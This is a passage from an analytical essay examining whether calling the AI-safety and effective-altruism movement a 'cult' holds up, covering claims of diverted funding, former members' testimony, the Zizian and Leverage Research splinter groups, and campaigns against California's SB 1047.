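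This is good evidence that a few frightening headlines don't make individuals forget about bias or job losses. But a participant can give every risk a high rating, whereas an editor who puts extinction on the front page has to leave something else off it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly says that the experiments leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. Hoes was careful to tell the University of Zurich only that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the rationalist site LessWrong, was less careful and took the study to show that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

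Warnings about extinction may not even attract more attention than warnings about concrete harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argued that concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. They said that campaigns about existential risk had not produced sustained mobilisation. That judgement may be out of date, because they wrote before autumn 2026, when a warning about extinction started the biggest public argument about AI so far.

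### Money

The largest sums belong to the companies. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) notes that OpenAI raised up to $40 billion in April 2025 explicitly to pursue AGI. Swoboda and colleagues cite $25.2 billion of investment in generative AI in 2023, nearly eight times the 2022 total. They think the success of ChatGPT explains the increase better than talk of extinction does. Investors put in this money in the hope of profit, and few of them would otherwise have funded research into discriminatory software.

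Charitable money is a better test, because a foundation could plausibly fund either cause. In November 2023, governments met in Britain to discuss catastrophic risks from AI. That same week, ten foundations including Ford and MacArthur pledged more than $200 million for AI in the public interest, including work on civil rights and workers. The pledge was less than 1% of that year's investment in generative AI, which supports the critics' complaint that present harms get too little money, but not the claim that the money went to AI safety instead. To show that it did, a researcher would have to find funders who cut grants for work on present harms when they began funding work on extinction risk, or applicants who lost grants for that reason.

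The clearest evidence of diverted money concerns global poverty rather than AI ethics. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*, by the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, collects old forum posts in which effective altruists discuss using global poverty to attract people they hoped to interest in AI risk. William MacAskill wrote in 2012 that, for anyone who took the arguments seriously, "alleviating global poverty is dwarfed by existential risk mitigation". Jonas Vollmer, whose organisation prioritised the long-term future, said in 2018 that "it's just much easier to fundraise for poverty charities". Even Brennan complained in 2017 that people who gave only to Yudkowsky's institute were writing introductions full of poverty examples.

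Weiss-Blatt opposes strict AI regulation and chose the posts to make a case, but they are the members' own words. If donors gave because of malaria and their money went to AI safety, the people who lost out were poor people at risk of malaria, not people rejected by hiring software. Misleading recruits about a group's purpose is also closer to what people fear in a cult than believing in superintelligence is. However, the members discussed the practice on public websites, where some objected to it.

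Researchers' time is another limited resource. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched the proceedings of 12 conferences from 2020 to 2025 and found 2,874 papers purely on safety, 2,959 purely on ethics and 609 that mixed the two. Safety had not crowded ethics out of these conferences, although two of the 12 specialise in ethics, which raises the ethics count. Most researchers stayed within their own field, and 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same category. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) analysed 3,555 papers and found several problems that both fields work on, so some effort may be wasted because the two groups do the same work separately.

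### Political effort

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other present problems. He vetoed the best-known bill on catastrophic risk, partly because, he said, it concentrated on the largest models and overlooked dangers from smaller, specialised ones. Swoboda and colleagues cite this as evidence that politicians can deal with present harms while debating future ones, and add that President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. These examples refute the idea that concern about extinction keeps every other issue off the agenda. They can't show whether legislators would have passed stronger laws against discrimination if they had spent less time on catastrophe.

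Politicians have also repeated the distraction argument. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the British House of Lords concluded that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, though it said catastrophic risks could not be ruled out.

The two camps sometimes support the same policies. Groups in both opposed a measure in a budget bill that would have restricted state laws on AI, and the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025. Both camps had good reason to oppose it, since it threatened laws on biased software as well as laws on catastrophic risk. People from both Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund also signed the September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, and the independent audits it proposed could cover discrimination as well as dangerous abilities.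 Like Yudkowsky, Torres supports a much more drastic policy, which Brennan describes as a moratorium on AI research, possibly a permanent one.

Political effort spent on measures that both camps support isn't taken from either one. The camps are more likely to conflict over details, such as whether a law should cover only the largest models. A regulator with ten inspectors would also have to choose between testing new models for dangerous abilities and investigating complaints about hiring software.

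### What "cult" adds to the complaint

Critics can make the complaint about resources without using the word "cult". Kris Shrishak's *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* describes a letter warning European policymakers that technology executives' claims about AGI are "manifestly bound with their financial imperatives and not rigorous science". The letter asked officials not to base policy on speculation. Officials can follow that advice or respond with evidence that the dangers are no longer speculative.

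Calling AI safety a cult adds an explanation of why, in the critics' view, money and attention went to the wrong place, which is that believers can't respond to evidence. If that were true, critics would be wasting their time sending AI safety funders better research on present harms, and would do better to persuade legislators to ignore those funders. Critics could test the claim by checking whether funders change their grants when the evidence changes, which neither the history of eugenics nor a billionaire's hope of uploading his mind can show.

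Calling AI safety a cult can also hurt the critics who do it. An AI ethics critic who wants compulsory audits may need votes from legislators who care mainly about catastrophe, and those legislators will find it harder to cooperate with someone who has called their advisers a cult. Opponents of regulation can also quote the accusation, and if a bill fails because its supporters have discredited one another, people won't get the protection from biased software that it would have provided.

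## Former members who call the movement a cult

Émile Torres attacks effective altruism both as a scholar and as a former member. In *Highway to Hell*, a Population Balance podcast interview, the host praises Torres's knowledge and "lived experience" of the movement. Former members have seen how a group behaves in private, so the word "cult" sounds more like evidence coming from them than from an investor. But former members may also need to explain why they joined, and their new allies may want to hear the worst. Leaving doesn't prove anyone right, either. Jacob Coxon left a company to support the warnings about AI, so anyone who believes people merely because they left would have to believe him too.

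### The argument among sociologists

Sociologists of religion have argued for decades about how far to trust former members. Bryan Wilson, who taught at Oxford, was among the most sceptical. He thought people who leave a new religious movement and then denounce it need to justify themselves, so they tend to retell their past as an "atrocity story" in which others deceived them. The American sociologist David Bromley reserved the term "apostate" for former members who join an organised opposition to their old group, which most do not. He thought these opponents help shape an apostate's story, because they need accounts of captivity and escape to justify acting against the group.

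Benjamin Zablocki compared the accounts of people who had left a religious group with those of people who had stayed, and found them about equally reliable. He studied one group, so his result doesn't show that every former member is reliable, but it makes it hard to defend dismissing them as a rule. People who stay have motives too, since they may depend on the group for friends or a salary. Robert Balch complained that a 1994 collection of studies of the Children of God relied on committed members and the group's own literature, without checking either against former members' accounts.

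Eileen Barker spent nearly seven years studying members of the Unification Church (the "Moonies"), former members, people who had declined to join, and similar people who had never been involved. She concluded that brainwashing did not explain why people joined. A study of AI safety that compared the same kinds of groups would be more useful than essays by people who hated or loved the movement.

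Former members' accounts can mislead readers even when each one is honest, because people who leave contentedly rarely write about it. Suppose 1,000 people leave a movement that treated 20 of them badly. If half of those 20 publish their stories, and only 1% of the other 980 do, readers will find ten accounts of bad treatment and about ten of an ordinary departure. They might conclude that the movement mistreated half of the people who left, when it mistreated 2% of them. The ten accounts of bad treatment could all be accurate, and the movement should still answer them.

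### What Torres alleges

Torres made the fullest case for calling the movement a cult in December 2025, in an essay on how effective altruism "instantiates a cult". Torres returned to the subject in September 2026 because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and Torres expected the sale to bring the movement billions of dollars. Torres's 2023 Truthdig article, *Fraud, Lies, Exploitation and Eugenic Fantasies*, makes many of the same allegations and quotes more of the press reports behind them.

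| Allegation | What is documented | What Torres infers |
|---|---|---|
| The movement produced Sam Bankman-Fried | William MacAskill had lunch with him in 2012 and encouraged him to earn money in order to give it away. A jury later convicted him of fraud. | The movement's ethics led to the crime |
| Leaders lied about Bankman-Fried's modest life | MacAskill told a *New Yorker* reporter about an old Toyota and a beanbag bed, but not about a penthouse in the Bahamas | They meant to deceive, to help him gain wealth and power |
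| MacAskill misled the public about his own modesty | He said on television that he gives away more than half his income. An unnamed publicist told Torres of a $10 million budget for promoting his book. | The boast was hypocritical |
| The movement secretly bought a "castle" | A charity in the movement bought Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford, in 2022 | Leaders hid a luxury from their own members |

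Torres's years inside the movement add little to these allegations. By Torres's own account, a colleague called effective altruism "the devil" in 2019, and Torres came to agree within months. The house, the book and the collapse of Bankman-Fried's exchange all date from 2022. Torres learned about them from the press and from sources, so readers should judge the allegations as they would any journalist's reporting.

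Two of Torres's accusations grew stronger between 2023 and 2026. In 2023 Torres wrote that leaders were lying about Bankman-Fried "by omission", and in 2026 that they "intentionally spread lies". Torres also wrote in 2023 that MacAskill had "floated" a ceiling of $10 million for the book, and in 2026 that his billionaire friends "had given him" that sum, although Torres still calls it a ceiling, meaning a limit on spending, in the next sentence. Wilson would have expected a former member's story to grow like this, but Torres may just have become more certain.

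The evidence about intent is mixed. A senior member told the *New Yorker* that the contradictions in Bankman-Fried's way of life were widely known but "somehow unexamined". That sounds as much like wishful thinking as like a plan to deceive. Donors' money for publicizing the book isn't personal income, so MacAskill could accept it and still give away half of what he earned. But viewers who heard only about the giving would have had a misleadingly humble picture of his circumstances.

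Wytham Abbey is the best-documented case. Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, lists two grants totalling £17.3 million to buy, renovate and run it as a conference venue. Its backers later withdrew their support for that use, and the charity sold the house for less than £6 million, according to Civil Society's *Historic manor house sold by crypto-backed charity for under £6m* (2026). The New Atlantis' *Shouldn’t charity serve the needs of recipients, not givers?* puts the purchase price at £15 million and says that the money could have saved 3,458 lives from malaria, but this ignores the resale. On the magazine's own figures, the loss of about £9 million, not counting renovation, could have saved roughly 2,000 lives, which is a serious failure for a movement that prides itself on such calculations.

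It is less clear that the purchase was secret. Many members first heard of the house from a post by Torres in late 2022, and one was "shocked, angry, and upset". But Torres quotes a *New Yorker* article from August of that year to show how leaders justified the purchase. If the article was about the house, anyone could have read about it months before Torres's post.

The Truthdig article has better evidence, from other insiders, of control over members' lives, which extravagance doesn't show. *The good delusion* (2022) recounts that Carla Zoe Cremer was once so committed that a German magazine profiled her conversion when she was 22. In 2019 someone leaked her a Centre for Effective Altruism document about a trial system for scoring people who attended its conferences. Points for intelligence began only above an IQ of 120. People who worked on poverty or climate change scored low, and those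 who worked on AI or for the movement's own organisations scored highest. Torres calls this "exactly the sort of thing that cults do". Universities and employers also rank people privately, but few would present themselves as a charitable movement and mark someone down for working on poverty.

In early 2023, about ten effective altruists anonymously published a long critique of the movement, saying that open criticism put at risk their careers and their "likelihood of ever getting funded again". They still belonged to the movement, so they had no need to justify leaving it. Their statement supports the premise that social pressure shapes belief in the movement. However, it describes a fear of punishment rather than an actual case, and they were able to publish the critique on the movement's own forum.

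### Objections to Torres, and Torres's side

Readers can check the most useful objections to Torres's reliability against the original sources. Several were collected by a pseudonymous critic who claims to be an outsider, though some effective altruists doubt that. Torres wrote in *Salon* that the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves had suggested it might be better to transfer wealth from the poor to the rich. In the interview Torres quoted, Greaves said that something might be even better than giving to the global poor, and her main example was reducing the risk of human extinction.

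Torres has also often criticised a 2013 dissertation by Nick Beckstead, an early longtermist. In Current Affairs' *Why Effective Altruism and “Longtermism” Are Toxic Ideologies* (2023), Torres says Beckstead would prioritise saving lives in rich countries over saving lives in poor ones. Beckstead replied that he had compared the effects of saving one life in each place, and that lives in poor countries cost much less to save. If saving a life costs £4,000 in a poor country and £1 million in a rich one, the money should go to the rich country only when each life saved there does more than 250 times as much for the future. Torres left out this difference in cost. Beckstead's comparison isn't a proposal to neglect the poor, though a reader may still find it repellent, as Torres does.

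Cremer, who had no obvious wish to protect the movement, made another correction. Torres had said publicly that they were "forcibly" removed as co-author of a paper that Cremer and Luke Kemp later published. Cremer remembered that she and Kemp had decided to part ways with Torres over the paper's content and tone, and that Torres had agreed. She didn't know whether anyone had put pressure on Kemp. The episode fits Wilson's worry about how people remember a break, though Torres thanked Cremer for correcting the record and apologised for any misremembering.

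Torres says that they became unwelcome in the movement after starting to criticise it, and that anonymous accounts then sent threats, including one that "an EA superhero will break your kneecaps". The senders can't be identified from the messages. Such treatment would make anyone angry, but Torres's account could still be accurate. Torres was also criticising the movement when the press mostly admired it. *Selling "longtermism"* (2022), which attacks the movement's publicity, appeared two months before Bankman-Fried's exchange collapsed. Torres has a financial interest, having asked readers for paid subscriptions in the 2026 essay, but the people Torres criticises also earn their living from one side of the argument.

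Torres's philosophical objections don't depend on anyone's honesty. Nathan Robinson, who interviewed Torres for Current Affairs, pointed out that a longtermist could accept every strange conclusion Torres describes and ask which premise is wrong. Those premises can make even a tiny probability matter a great deal. Nick Bostrom has estimated that as many as 10⁵⁸ people could live in the future. An action with a one in 10⁴⁰ chance of making all those lives possible would be worth 10¹⁸ lives on average, more than 100 million times the number of people alive today. Torres replied that we have no idea what the world will be like in a million years, so we should work on problems we understand, and that it is not a catastrophe like a death if a possible person is never born. Both positions are respectable in philosophy and count against longtermism, but they don't address the fear that AI may kill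 people who are already alive.

### Leavers who use the word differently

*An interview with someone who left Effective Altruism* (2024), on the mathematician Cathy O'Neil's blog mathbabe, gives a milder account. The interviewee, called E, helped start a student chapter of One for the World, which asks students to pledge at least 1% of their future income to effective charities. E started the chapter with others at St Andrews in Scotland, then worked for the organisation for almost two years. E's job included studying the Centre for Effective Altruism's advice to student organisers, and E was alarmed by how "intensely strategic" the organisers were about drawing other 19-year-olds into events, then a mentorship programme, then a new career. E also describes senior people who had young assistants collect their laundry, on the grounds that their own time was better spent on AI.

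E's testimony about recruitment is first-hand, and E is careful about its limits. When O'Neil asked about AI alignment, E explained it briefly and added, "I'm really not the right person to ask." E had used the word "cult" when the two first met. When O'Neil brought it up again, E began by saying that it did not fit everyone, and that many people had joined for good reasons and stayed for them. E did say that students were "kind of brainwashed". But many students at E's own organisation cancelled their pledges once the payments started, so at least that part of the movement did not have much control over them. E still gives 1% and is on good terms with every former colleague, which would be unusual after leaving a high-control group. E thinks it helped that the organisation was at the edge of the movement.

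Other early participants use "cult" for groups that they say became involved in the movement. *The sad decline of effective altruism*, by someone who discovered Giving What We Can in the late 2000s, describes a wholesome movement that became "entangled with cults". *EA 1.0 vs EA 2.0* alleges that one group, Leverage Research, "infiltrated and took over" effective altruism. This accusation differs from Torres's because a movement infiltrated by a cult is partly its victim. Supporting it requires evidence about who controlled which organisation, and when.

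### Checking the testimony

E saw student recruitment firsthand, whereas Torres heard about the book budget from someone else. Documents can help make up for a lack of firsthand knowledge, as the funder's page does for Wytham Abbey and the leaked scoring system does for Cremer's account. They also help when a witness is easy to discredit. Asterisk's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* says that most members of dysfunctional rationalist groups are in precarious positions, for example because they are mentally ill, unemployed or survivors of abuse, and that vulnerable people are more likely to be mistreated. Readers who believe only calm and successful former members will therefore miss many of the people with the most to report.

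Agreement among former members is strong evidence only if they reached their views separately. Suppose a former member is twice as likely to report bullying if it happened as if it didn't. Three independent reports then multiply the odds that it happened by 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. If the second and third people are only repeating what they read in the first one's essay, the odds just double. Torres cites both Cremer and the ten anonymous critics, so a reader who treats Torres as another independent witness to the same facts counts some of the evidence twice.

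Even the best of this testimony can't show that the claim about AI is false, or that it needs no answer. E denies having any expertise in AI, and the loss of £9 million on a manor house doesn't show that the people responsible are wrong about superintelligence.

It can, however, be a reason to trust some people's statements less. If MacAskill gave reporters a misleading picture of one donor, they should check what he says about the next. That is no reason to doubt a researcher who never belonged to the movement, or even a member who had nothing to do with Bankman-Fried.

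Former members' testimony could also be relevant to who should shape the law, but only if it concerns a particular adviser, for example by showing that he concealed who paid him. The ten anonymous critics suggest a question for any expert whose salary comes from a funder with a view on AI, including the companies. A legislative committee could ask what would happen to the expert's funding if he changed his mind.

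## Splinter groups used as evidence against the whole movement

The grimmest evidence in cult charges comes from splinter groups, small groups that grew out of the rationalist community and then broke with it or were cut off by it. The best known are the Zizians, whom the authorities have linked to six violent deaths, and Leverage Research, where former staff describe panic attacks and a belief in demons.

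### The Zizians

Ziz LaSota, a computer engineering graduate from Alaska, moved to the San Francisco Bay Area hoping to join the rationalists and effective altruists. She attended events at the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on clearer thinking. Her ideas worried the staff, and they stopped inviting her. They were especially worried by her theory that the two halves of a brain can have different genders and conflicting values. In 2019 she and three others protested at a CFAR retreat, and police arrested all four. The protesters accused CFAR and Yudkowsky's institute of discriminating against trans women and misusing donations. Afterwards an anonymous rationalist published a warning that named the group "Zizians" and called it a cult, years before newspapers did. The people given that name don't use it, and deny belonging to any group.

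| Date and place | Who died | Prosecution |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022, Vallejo, California | Emma Borhanian, a member. Her landlord, Curtis Lind, shot her during what he described as a group attack on him. | Suri Dao and Alexander Leatham face charges over the attack, with a trial due in January 2027 |
| December 2022, Chester Heights, Pennsylvania | Richard and Rita Zajko, a member's parents | Prosecutors charged their daughter Michelle with murder in June 2026. She has denied killing them. |
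| January 2025, Vallejo | Curtis Lind, who was due to testify about the 2022 attack | Prosecutors charged Maximilian Snyder with murder |
| January 2025, Coventry, Vermont | David Maland, a Border Patrol agent, and Ophelia Bauckholt, a member, in a shootout after a traffic stop | Teresa Youngblut has pleaded not guilty to murdering Maland and could face the death penalty |

Two of the six dead were therefore members of the group themselves, one shot by Lind and the other by a border agent.

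WHYY's *A year after border agent’s killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* reported that seven Zizians were in jail in three states in early 2026, all awaiting trial. The cases have moved slowly since. In June, the Pennsylvania prosecutor conceded, "We don't have a smoking gun", but said he was certain that Michelle Zajko was in the house and had arranged the killings (VTDigger, 2026). She had told reporters a year earlier, "My friends and I aren’t a murder cult" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

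In Vermont, the Justice Department accuses Youngblut of murdering a Border Patrol agent and assaulting two others (*Seattle Woman Indicted for Murder of U.S. Border Patrol Agent in Vermont*). Her lawyer wrote in July 2026 that there were reasons to doubt the "accuracy and forthrightness" of the official accounts (Keays 2026, *‘Substantial concerns’*). On 28 September the court held the case's first hearing in more than a year, and the judge complained that prosecutors and defence were exchanging evidence too slowly (Keays 2026, *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*).

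The authorities call LaSota the group's leader, but the charges against her in Maryland concern guns, drugs and trespassing, not the deaths. A judge there ordered an evaluation of whether she was fit to stand trial. By 12 November she was planning to represent herself in the federal gun case (Fenton, 2026, *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*).

### Leverage Research

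Leverage Research was closer to the centre of effective altruism than the Zizians ever were. It hosted the Effective Altruism Summits of 2013 and 2014, which were among the movement's first large conferences. Running a conference brings contacts and some prestige, but it is weak evidence for the claim that Leverage "took over" the movement.

Ozy Brennan, the critic of the TESCREAL concept, interviewed ten people with ties to splinter groups for Asterisk in August 2025. Brennan is a rationalist and knew some of the interviewees personally, including former partners and the father of Brennan's child's best friend. The interviewees probably spoke more freely than they would have to a reporter, but Brennan may also have been inclined to judge the wider community kindly.

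Leverage was trying to build a complete theory of psychology, called Connection Theory. In "charting", staff drew diagrams of how a person's goals and beliefs fitted together. In "belief reporting", people resolved to tell the truth and then said what they "really" believed. Belief reporting could itself do damage, because someone who felt briefly annoyed with a partner might report not loving them and end the relationship.

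When the theory turned out to be incomplete, researchers tried bodywork and other alternative practices. They came to think that mental processes could pass between people through tiny facial expressions, and called these processes "demons". The term began as a metaphor, but many later took the occult literally. In some research groups, even deciding who would fetch the groceries meant working around colleagues' beliefs about magic. Leverage eventually split into factions that fought one another with occult rituals.

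Researchers at Leverage lived together and mostly dated one another, and the organisation provided their meals and transport and handled their post. Research groups kept their work secret from each other, so the healthier ones could not restrain the others. Some people who left were helpless outside the organisation.

This is a good deal of control over people's lives, but Brennan's interviewees insisted that no single person was to blame. A trainer who broke someone down in a six-hour session might be losing sleep over panic attacks from a session she had been put through herself. ICSA's usual marks of a cult include a controlling leader, but these accounts describe harm without one. Experiences also varied widely, and groups with practical projects, such as one developing a cryptocurrency, tended to be healthier.

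### How critics use these groups

In June 2023 Marc Andreessen linked to an account of life around two rationalist organisations when he called AI risk a cult. The killings linked to the Zizians gave later critics stronger material. In January 2026 the Washington Examiner's *‘Zizian’ suspect to represent self at trial* (2026) described the group as a "transgender death-obsessed cult". By October the same newspaper was emphasising AI. Cathell (2026), in *Meet the AI doomsday death cult connected to a cross-country killing spree*, said the group had "one shared mission: thwarting the rise of artificial intelligence". The defendants had been in jail throughout, so their conduct can't explain the new emphasis, but attacks on "doomers" had surged after Coxon's resignation. The timing doesn't prove that anyone chose the label to support those attacks, but readers were far more likely in October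 than in January to connect it with people asking for regulation.

The killings do not fit the supposed mission well. Lind was a landlord who had sued members for unpaid rent and later became a witness against them. Maland had pulled over a car. The Pennsylvania prosecutor said it was hard to speculate about why anyone killed the Zajkos. Members do seem to have feared AI, but they also held radical views about veganism and gender, and sharing a belief does not show that it motivated the killings.

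Brennan blames a different belief, the Zizians' obscure version of decision theory (the study of how to choose between actions), under which one should always escalate when threatened. The rule has some appeal because nobody gains by threatening a person who is certain to fight back, but it works much less well against an armed border agent who has never heard of it. Brennan admits that any account of the group's inner life is speculative, but notes that members had argued for the theory for years before the violence.

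If Brennan is right, the killings are connected to the rationalists through a decision theory that grew out of Yudkowsky's work. But plenty of people fear AI without having any opinion about decision theory. The case also fits poorly with the idea of a leader who controls followers, since Snyder seems to have had little contact with LaSota before his arrest beyond reading her blog.

Other writers make a more careful argument from the same material. In his newsletter The Ruffian, Ian Leslie says that most rationalists are appalled by the Zizians, then uses Brennan's essay to argue that the case is "not wholly anomalous". Duncan's complaint about the rationalists' history is similar. Both writers are asking about the community as a whole, so replying that the Zizians were expelled doesn't answer them.

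### Two percentages

Anyone who infers from the Zizians that people who fear AI are dangerous has confused two percentages. Courthouse News puts the group at roughly ten known members. Suppose that all ten think AI threatens humanity. Then

P(fears AI, given Zizian) = 10 / 10 = 100%

The inference needs the reverse, the share of people who fear AI who become Zizians. The 63% of Americans in the *Politico* poll who saw at least a moderate risk of extinction amount to about 165 million adults, so

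P(Zizian, given fears AI) = 10 / 165,000,000 = about 1 in 16 million

By Bayes' theorem, learning that someone fears AI multiplies the chance that they are a Zizian by

P(fears AI, given Zizian) / P(fears AI) = 1 / 0.63 = about 1.6

Multiplying a minute probability by 1.6 leaves it minute. A belief that most of the country holds can't pick out ten people.

A critic could fairly object that telling a pollster about a moderate risk is very different from organising one's life around it. The rationalist community is therefore a better group to compare the Zizians against. It has no membership list, but if it contains 5,000 people, ten Zizians would be one in 500.

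On the same assumption, and if all ten came from the community, a rationalist is about 50,000 times as likely as the average American adult to be a Zizian. The figure would be just as high for a university of 5,000 people if the ten had met there. Every small group starts somewhere, so a single case can't show that the place where it started is unusually dangerous.

### Whether rationalists produce more of these groups

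The stronger argument relies on the number of groups. Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen with very strange beliefs, though some seem to have done no harm. Besides the Zizians and Leverage, Brennan describes Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival whose leader faces an allegation of rape. When a follower objected to something he had done, he would ask several others about it and send whichever one agreed with him to talk to the objector.

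If the community averaged 5,000 people between 2009, when LessWrong opened, and 2025, six groups formed in 80,000 person-years, or about one per 13,000. A university with 13,000 students would have the same rate if one such group formed there each year, and most universities would be alarmed by that. If the community averaged 20,000 people, the equivalent would be one group every four years. The conclusion depends heavily on the community's average size, which nobody knows, but even the lower rate is a reason to investigate.

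Murder rates are less useful here. If prosecutors are right, members killed four people outside the group. Over the same 80,000 person-years, that is 5 per 100,000 a year, close to the ordinary American rate. Counting only the two years or so in which the four died makes the rate about eight times as high. The suspects also all have ties to one small group, so the deaths are closer to one event than to four, and a rate estimated from one event is unreliable.

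One of Brennan's interviewees suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, but that their dysfunction is more interesting. Abusive workplaces are common, but theories about demons are rare in them. To test the interviewee's suspicion, a researcher would need to compare rationalists with similar people. Many members of the troubled groups were vulnerable people living in the Bay Area, which has very high rents and a long history of groups devoted to exploring the mind, such as the Esalen Institute. Other intense communities of young people there would make a fairer comparison than the American population. The researcher would have to choose these communities before looking at their records, use the same definition of a harmful group for each, and search equally hard in all of them, since ten frank interviews by an insider might reveal trouble in many places that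 have never made the news.

Another comparison would help to separate the effect of the belief from that of the community. Many people who fear AI, including academics and staff at AI companies, have no link to the rationalists. If they form such groups as rarely as their colleagues who don't fear AI, the cause is more likely to be something about rationalist life. A higher rate would make the belief itself a suspected cause, though the belief could still be true.

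### Why the groups form

Brennan thinks part of the trouble began with Yudkowsky's *Sequences*, the blog posts that brought the community together. They seem to promise that readers can learn to think better, solve their own problems and join a small elite shaping humanity's future. This attracts people who want an authority to perfect them and give them a role. Most find ordinary people and summer barbecues instead, and some who are disappointed keep looking. Brennan has also suggested that the community draws people who already distrust authority and enjoy knowing things that others don't. If so, some members might have joined a strange group anyway.

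Rationalists admire people who "take ideas seriously", by acting on everything an idea implies, and who will break conventions to reach a goal. Brennan credits these habits with early and correct views about COVID-19, but they also make a wrong theory far more harmful. They can also lead people to substitute someone else's judgement for their own. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who knew both Zizians and people at Leverage, told Brennan that rationalists "do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities". Her remark gives some support to the premise that social pressure shapes what members believe.

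Fear of AI also plays a part. People who expect human extinction but lack the skills to work on preventing it may attach themselves to any project that promises to help, or spend months trying to repair their own psychology. Such high stakes can also make almost any sacrifice seem worthwhile. Critics are right to worry about this, but the same reasoning tempts people in other movements who believe lives depend on their work, whether or not they are correct about the danger.

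The same beliefs produced different results at Benton House, an early group house for rationalists. Mike Blume arrived there depressed and unemployed, and used to get himself out of bed by thinking that the future of the universe depended on it. His housemates helped him learn to program, and he now works as a programmer and gives to charity. Brennan found that groups tended to stay healthy when they had practical goals they could visibly fail at, and to go wrong when members spent their days analysing one another. CFAR is a partial exception because it also works on psychology, but it mostly tests its techniques on outside volunteers for about an hour each and drops the techniques that don't help.

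Isolation makes the problems in such groups worse, and other rationalists sometimes added to it. Leverage staff had to defend their employer at parties, so they went to fewer parties and lost touch with people who might have told them that something was wrong. Brennan advises people with a friend in such a group to stay in contact, talk about ordinary things, and avoid making the friend defend the group. Telling a member that the group is a cult is likely to isolate them further.

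## State legislation: attacks on the people behind the bills

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have been the first American law to require safety tests of the largest AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The bill's opponents had criticised its provisions, the movement its drafters came from, and the business interests of one drafter. Legislators had good reason to examine the criticisms of the provisions and the business interests, but much less reason to care about the movement.

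### What SB 1047 required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB-1047 in February 2024. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the bill covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Developers would have had to test these models for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make a biological weapon, and report safety incidents. *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) reports that they would also have had to undergo annual audits, certify compliance under penalty of perjury, and withhold any model with an "unreasonable risk" of "critical harm".

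The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed three sponsors of the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of a nonprofit that works on extinction risk; Encode Justice, a youth organisation; and Economic Security California Action, a progressive group. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported it. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several trade associations opposed it.

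The loudest opponents were Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, a firm that funds and trains start-ups. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* describes their campaign. Andreessen Horowitz set up a website with a form letter that voters could send to their representatives. Y Combinator organised a letter from start-ups that claimed developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener called this "categorically false". A developer who lied on the certificate could have been prosecuted for perjury, but not one who simply failed to foresee misuse. Both firms also presented the bill as a ploy by the market leaders to keep out small competitors, but no large technology company publicly supported it at the time, and both firms owned stakes in OpenAI.

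### Objections to the text

Opponents also had more serious objections. In August, Andreessen Horowitz's chief legal officer sent Wiener a 14-page letter arguing that the bill was too vague to follow and would favour closed models over open-source ones. Anyone can modify an open-source model, so the company that publishes it can't control what others do with it and might decide that publishing was too great a legal risk. The AI researcher Andrew Ng wanted lawmakers to regulate harmful uses of AI, such as fake pornography, rather than the models themselves. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face shared the bill's aim of making developers accountable, but told Goldman that its drafters had forgotten the public bodies and groups of researchers who also train models.

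Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI* criticized the bill for using variations of the word "reasonable" more than 30 times. Courts have long decided whether doctors and drivers took reasonable care, so the repeated use of the word isn't damning. But courts had little experience deciding what care is reasonable when releasing an AI model, so developers had some reason to worry.

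Wiener could answer objections like these by changing the bill, and he did. KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote* reports that he dropped a proposed regulatory division and the attorney general's power to sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe happened. Anthropic, which had refused to support the earlier version, then moved towards supporting the bill. Ng still opposed it, though he told KQED that "a bad bill is better than a very bad bill".

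### "EA just doing EA things"

Other critics of SB 1047 focused on who was behind it. When someone posted a list of supporters with ties to effective altruism, Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan, replied, "EA just doing EA things." The newsletter From the New World called the Center for AI Safety an "extremist organization" and said Sam Bankman-Fried had funded it. Pirate Wires, a technology publication, called the bill "Effective Altruism's AI Bill" in a headline.

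The article in Reason moves from Eliezer Yudkowsky's remarks about bombing data centres, through Bankman-Fried's fraud, to a draft federal bill by a different organisation that would have let officials seize computer hardware. It concedes that SB 1047's language was milder, but calls it "deceptively milder" and says the drafters had hidden their authoritarianism in it. If both harsh and mild wording are signs of authoritarianism, nothing Wiener wrote could have counted in his favour. Daniel Jeffries, the head of an AI start-up, applied similar reasoning to Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety. In a post that Weekly Digest reproduces, he called Hendrycks "charming, measured, intelligent and incredibly dangerous", arguing that the most dangerous people can lie convincingly about their intentions. Jeffries also objected to the bill's vague standards, on grounds that didn't depend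 on Hendrycks's character.

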